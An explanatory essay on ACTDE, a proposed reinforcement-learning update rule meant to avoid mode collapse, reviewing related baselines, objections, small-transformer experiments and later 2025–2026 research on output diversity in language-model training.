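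Other researchers who use action-dependent baselines want to reduce noise without changing the optimum, so they have to prevent this. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) train another function to predict what the baseline misses, then add the baseline back before computing the gradient. *Off-OAB* (2024) deals with actions made of several components, such as the movements of a robot's joints, and lets the baseline for each component depend only on the others. That method can't be used here because a single word has no other components.

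A commenter on the post gave the example of *Q-Prop* (2016). In that paper, Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues subtracted a linear approximation of the critic from the return, then restored the original gradient by adding a correction term that they could calculate directly. They reported that the method needed much less data than trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each step. Applied to ACTDE, the correction would be the missing sum Σ q(a)·∇π(a). If q were exact, this sum would supply the entire ordinary gradient, and the collapse would return.

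Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), including four of Q-Prop's five authors, re-examined these methods in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. They split the noise in the gradient into parts due to the states visited, the action sampled and later events. A baseline can reduce only the part due to the action. On a simulated humanoid, with plain discounted returns, later events caused so much of the noise that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. With a less noisy estimate of the return, a perfect baseline would have helped, but the learned ones did no better than baselines that ignored the action.

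Q-Prop's gains came instead from a bias in its code, which rescaled the main term of the gradient but not the correction. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled both terms, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO on two simulated robots, while the biased original did better than either. On a simpler balancing task, all three performed almost identically.

The failure to reduce noise does not count against ACTDE, which deliberately leaves out the correction to change where the policy ends up. They also warn that a flexible enough critic, if fitted to the current batch of data before the policy update, can match that batch perfectly and reduce the learning signal to zero. In Q-Prop the correction term would still train the policy, but under ACTDE the policy would not change, so the order in which a program updates the critic and the policy matters.

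### Problems with several steps

Turner had not analysed multi-step tasks, and he asked in a footnote whether logits might still grow without limit there. Under his simplified rule they cannot, as long as each state-action pair has its own table entry and the same error updates both the logit and q. The relation between the logit and q then holds at every state. Each update moves q towards r + γ·v(s′), which is bounded if the rewards are bounded and the text has a maximum length, so the logits are bounded too.

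What does not carry over is the match with the KL penalty. Suppose a model writes ten words, choosing between two options each time, and earns a reward of 5 for one particular sentence and nothing for any other. It starts at 50/50 everywhere, with q₀ = 0 and η = α = 1. At the last word of the right sentence, ACTDE ends with a logit gap of 5, so the model picks the right word 99.3% of the time. The expected reward just before that word is 0.993 × 5 = 4.97, which becomes the gap at the ninth word. In general, if V is the expected reward after a correct word, the expected reward before it is

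V·e^V/(1 + e^V)

Applying this ten times, starting from V = 5, gives 4.62. The model therefore writes the whole sentence with probability 4.62/5, or 92%.

A KL penalty of weight 1 is far more restrictive. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that without discounting, penalising every token is equivalent to penalising the divergence over complete texts. The bandit formula then applies to whole sentences. The correct sentence starts with a probability of 1/1,024, and the reward multiplies its weight by e^5, about 148, so its final probability is 148/(148 + 1,023), or 13%. ACTDE in effect applies the reward again at each of the ten words, while the KL penalty weighs all ten changes against a single reward. Language models write hundreds of words before they receive a reward, so "a finite amount of updating" could still take the policy very far from its starting point.

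### Objections about the policy it aims for

Some commenters questioned whether ACTDE's final policy is desirable, even when the method reaches it exactly. One gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for possibly injuring a coworker, and argued that its policy should collapse entirely away from the harmful action. If both actions start out equally likely and η = α, ACTDE ends with odds of e^10.1 to 1 against the harmful action. The robot then picks it about once in 24,000 choices, or once every 24 days at a thousand choices a day. The commenter also gave the example of +10 for saving a life and −10 for murder, where the same calculation leaves about a 1 in 485 million chance of choosing murder.

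Increasing the penalty from −10 to −20 lowers the robot's risk to about 1 in 540 million. But the designer then has to choose rewards according to the final odds they produce, whereas under ordinary reward maximisation it is enough for the harmful action to score lower. A KL penalty has the same weakness, because it also leaves some probability on every action the initial model might take.

Sourbut's objection about ice cream and a slap in the face concerns the total reward lost by never settling on the best action. In 10,000 episodes of the wedding bandit, a policy trained with the ordinary update and an exact v writes "party" about 10 times. A policy trained with ACTDE writes it about 3,800 times, and the reward it loses grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Sourbut qualified his objection by saying he thought humanity was very far from being able to optimise really important things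 greedily and safely. Too much randomness is also dangerous. The discussion under the post gives the example of breaking a leg to see what happens, which rules out many later experiments.

Turner's answer was about what training does to the network, so one might try to satisfy both of them by training with ACTDE and then always choosing the top-scoring word when the model is used. In the bandit with an even start, this gives "wedding" every time. It fails if the initial model already gives another word a much higher probability. If the model starts out writing "party" 90% of the time, ACTDE lowers this only to 85%, and choosing the top-scoring word would then give "party" every time.

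Another commenter asked whether the method amounts to training the network to predict rewards and then turning the predictions into samples. Turner agreed that the two are equivalent with a table and a uniform initial policy, and thought the same might be true of neural networks. He added that developers often want to start from a pretrained model, whose policy is not uniform. The formula for the final policy covers that case by including the initial policy as a factor. A developer could therefore leave the language model untouched, train a separate reward predictor, and add (η/α)·[q(a) − q₀(a)] to the model's logits when sampling. In the bandit, this produces the same words with the same probabilities as ACTDE. But Turner wanted the rewards to shape the circuits inside the model, which this approach leaves unchanged.

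## Tests on a small transformer and on later language models

Einhorn ran the only published test of ACTDE on a neural network. The network was minGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT architecture, with 3 layers, an embedding dimension of 12, and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". It played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, choosing each new move based on the history of moves. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* stated in advance that the theory's predictions were wrong if ACTDE collapsed in this network.

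### The game

The reward depended on the previous move and the current one:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 2 |
| Defect | −1.76 | −0.74 |

Defecting always earns more immediately, but it leaves the network facing a defector in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.5, the three strategies have these returns:

| Strategy | After cooperation | After defection | Average |
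|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.000 | −1.261 | −0.131 |
| Always defect | 1.261 | −1.477 | −0.108 |
| Alternate | 1.492 | −1.015 | 0.239 |

A network that has just cooperated and then alternates earns 2, then −1.76 at half weight, for a total of 1.12 over the two moves. Each later pair of moves counts a quarter as much as the one before, so the overall total is 1.12/(1 − 0.25), or 1.493. (Turner and Einhorn give 1.492, presumably from unrounded rewards.) Alternating is best whether the network has just cooperated or just defected, but only for discount factors between about 0.37 and 0.66. Below that range the network should always defect, and above it the network should always cooperate.

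In this game, a mode-collapsed network alternates between the two tokens with certainty. Counting tokens would not reveal the collapse, because such a network outputs both equally often.

### Results with PPO and ACTDE

PPO converged to pure alternation almost immediately. Its runs looked nearly identical whether or not Einhorn whitened the advantages (rescaled each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one). Detaching the value head, so that its errors no longer changed the rest of the network, made no difference either.

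ACTDE's runs varied, but all of them alternated with high probability at first and later drifted towards a mixture. Averaged over 10 trials, the probability of alternating rose above 90% and then fell to about 70% by epoch 10,000. In one run, it came close to 100% early on, fluctuated around 80% for the rest of the first 1,000 epochs, and later swung between about 40% and 90%.

ACTDE passed the test because no run settled on a pure strategy. But the difference from PPO might not have been visible in a short experiment. Einhorn's PPO chart covers 500 epochs, and an ACTDE run can also look collapsed over that period, as can happen early in training on the bandit problem.

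Turner and Einhorn also found ACTDE sensitive to whitening, to detaching the value and q heads, and to whether the value head used the loss from PPO or from ILQL, a method that trains language models with learned action values. Whitening scales small errors back up to the standard size, so the updates can stay large even as q improves. If the heads stay attached, training q also changes layers that the policy uses, which can shift the logits even when the ACTDE error is zero.

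### Softmax or uniform

Turner and Einhorn could not tell whether the policy was converging to a softmax over the average returns in the table above or to a uniform policy. The exponentials of the returns are 0.88 for always cooperating, 0.90 for always defecting and 1.27 for alternating, so the softmax gives probabilities of 29%, 29% and 42%. If a uniform policy means one third for each strategy, the two candidates differ by less than 9 percentage points on alternation. The average curve was still at about 70% when training ended, and a single run could swing by 50 points, so the experiment could hardly distinguish the two.

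"Uniform" may also mean something else here. Alternation starts at 50% in the PPO chart, which suggests that the chart counts pairs of consecutive moves. A network that chooses every move by a coin flip switches half the time, and it cooperates twice in a row and defects twice in a row a quarter of the time each. By that count, a policy at 42% alternation would switch less often than a random one, even though switching earns more.

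The softmax over returns is not what ACTDE's own equations give for this game in any case. It treats a strategy as one choice, while ACTDE adjusts the logits move by move. Suppose a table stores q for each previous move, q starts at zero, and the policy and critic learn at the same rate. Each logit then equals its q, and the values must satisfy q = r + 0.5·v(next state) while the policy is the softmax of q. Solving these equations gives:

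| Previous move | q(cooperate) | q(defect) | v | P(switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.140 | 1.389 | 1.280 | 56% |
| Defect | −1.120 | −1.351 | −1.222 | 56% |

For example, 1.140 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.280. So if the charts count pairs, the tabular theory predicts 56% alternation, and a coin flip would give 50%. A slow decline from 90% to 70% is consistent with either figure.

Turner and Einhorn leaned towards "uniform" because of one trial with a different reward matrix. Alternation again peaked above 90%, then fell to about 75%, and the probabilities went somewhat past the softmax levels for that matrix. A policy that converged smoothly to the softmax would have stopped at those levels. This is weak evidence, because in a run on the first matrix the probabilities also reached the softmax levels and then moved back towards alternation.

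Turner and Einhorn acknowledged that convergence to a uniform policy would be bad for ACTDE, because the final policy would then ignore the rewards. The tabular equations do not predict this convergence, since the policy should stop changing once q is accurate. An entropy bonus would pull the policy towards uniform, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters, might do the same. Turner and Einhorn mention neither in their post, so showing whether ACTDE itself caused the drift would require runs with both switched off.

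### No result on a language model

Einhorn also built trl_textworld, software for comparing PPO and ACTDE on pretrained language models playing a text adventure. The models never learned to play the game, so he could not compare the two methods. He had tested the software on models as large as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, using eight GPUs.

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn asked for someone to train a language model on human feedback with ACTDE. Turner offered 30 minutes of advice a week and help finding funding. Three and a half years later, no such run seems to have been published, and the name ACTDE rarely appears outside copies of the post.

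The closest later work on language models may be *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, which learns action values for training on human feedback. It keeps the usual KL-penalised objective, which Turner wanted to change, and proves its method equivalent, in a certain sense, to a version of PPO.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also study why reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs, but none tests ACTDE. Most of their language-model experiments use methods related to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. GRPO has no learned critic, so using ACTDE with it would require adding one.

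### Probability as a multiplier

Sinha and colleagues blame the fact that a policy updates on an outcome only as often as it produces it. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a, they prove that exact gradient training changes the log of their ratio at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

In the wedding bandit, this is the p(1 − p) calculated earlier. They describe the resulting divergence as exponential, but in the bandit the ratio eventually grows only linearly with time. They also say the result holds with any entropy or KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected reward, but adding either term changes the objective.

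Most usefully for language models, they argue that the likelier of two equally good answers gets the larger update and eventually takes over. This happens only if some answers are worse, because if every answer earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20% and earn 1, while wrong answers have the other 40% and earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, and their logits rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.08.

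The rest of the path follows from two quantities that stay constant. One is the sum of the three logits. The other is e^−z₂ − e^−z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the two correct answers, because the two logits always rise in the ratio e^z₁ to e^z₂. Together they give:

| Share of answers correct | Ratio of first to second correct answer |
|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.2 to 1 |
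| 99% | 8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 23 to 1 |

The ratio has no upper limit, so the second answer eventually disappears although it was never worse than the first.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, estimated from its frequency in the sampled group. A rare outcome then gets fewer but larger updates, and the policy converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. Applied to Turner's examples, with an even start for ACTDE and equal learning rates, the two methods would end up in different places:

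| Rewards | ACTDE | Reward divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding 1, party 0.5 | 62% / 38% | 67% / 33% |
| Cookies 11, pizza 10 | 73% / 27% | 52% / 48% |
| Wireheading 100, pizza 10 | about 10^39 to 1 | 91% / 9% |

Proportional probabilities are much less extreme when rewards are large, but they change if a constant is added to every reward. Adding 10 to both rewards in the first row would leave ACTDE's policy unchanged but change the proportional policy to 51% / 49%. The proportional rule also doesn't work with negative rewards, so it can't be used for Einhorn's game as he set it up.

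On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mostly on one region. Dividing by probability cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the gain was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Another grid had two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO ended up at the endpoint with 35 paths almost every time, even with an entropy bonus, while the modified version kept visiting both. However, the modified policy used only a few of the paths to each endpoint.

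Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on puzzles with several valid answers. The share of valid answers that the trained model could produce rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction and from 10% to 61% on Boolean expressions. The method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal graphs, one setting gave 44% with groups of 16 answers but 26% with groups of 32. Sinha and colleagues note that their method does not apply directly to PPO with a learned critic, the kind of method ACTDE was meant to change.

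### Objectives that ask for a narrow policy

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, looked instead at the policy that a KL-penalised objective defines as best. ACTDE shares that policy in the bandit. For two outputs with rewards R₁ and R₂, the ratio of their probabilities is then

(initial ratio) × exp[(R₁ − R₂)/β]

where β is the weight of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues' project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) uses 0.001 as an example of a low weight. With that value, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the ratio by e^10, or about 22,000. An algorithm that optimises this objective perfectly will still produce a narrow policy.

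If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the initial ratio remains, whatever the value of β. The two correct answers that started at 2 to 1 would therefore stay there. That is better than the 23 to 1 ratio from training without the penalty, but an answer that the initial model rarely gave stays rare.

Tabular ACTDE would also keep the ratio at 2 to 1, because both answers gain the same amount, but ACTDE with a neural critic might not. Suppose the model finds the first answer and q then learns to predict a reward of 1 for any correct answer. The first answer has gained a full logit and the second will gain nothing, so the ratio becomes 2e to 1, or about 5.4 to 1. The critic's quick generalisation might limit the damage from a badly specified reward, but here it would favour whichever solution the model found first.

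GX-Chen and colleagues' solution is to raise the reward of good outputs that the initial model rarely produces. Two outputs are equally likely under the target when R + β·ln(initial probability) is the same for both. In the example, the initially less likely answer needs β·ln 2 more reward, which is 0.0007 when β is 0.001. They report that this increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

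*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network cannot represent the target exactly, a small β causes collapse even if all correct answers earn the same reward. Training in effect minimises the divergence from the initial model minus (1/β) times the probability of a correct answer. For example, one policy might be right 99% of the time with varied answers, while another is right 99.9% of the time but always gives the same answer and has a divergence 5 higher. The narrow policy scores better on this objective when 0.009/β exceeds 5, or β is below 0.0018. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

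### Lost solutions and replay

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the narrowing directly. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check whether each answer is correct. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with several solutions each, including graph colouring and Python programming, and its checker also identifies which solution the model found. This avoids the weakness of per-token entropy, which counts a reworded answer as a different one. Their measure of diversity is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, so it does not rise merely because the model gets more answers right.

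They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with three algorithms on the five kinds of problem. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

Commercial models' answers varied even less. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, got all 1,024 of its answers to 128 graph-colouring problems right, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The models were tested only after their reinforcement learning, so that training may not have caused the lack of variety.

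To restore diversity, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on the stored examples, giving each equal weight however often the model had found it. Their main version adds this replay to a different algorithm. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them gave less diversity than equal weighting, with about 0.6 fewer solutions per problem on graph colouring.

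Replay conflicts with Turner's idea that a single situation should provide a finite amount of updating, since it rehearses the same solution throughout training. It maintains variety by rehearsing every stored solution equally. It cannot help with a solution the model has never found, and ACTDE would have the same limitation, since both learn only from what the model samples.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared replay with a KL penalty of varying strength. Averaged over the three kinds of problem where they could measure the initial diversity, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity gave fewer correct answers. On Python and on Pantry, a set of problems about choosing ingredients under constraints, the penalty did better, because the initial model already used a wide range of solutions.
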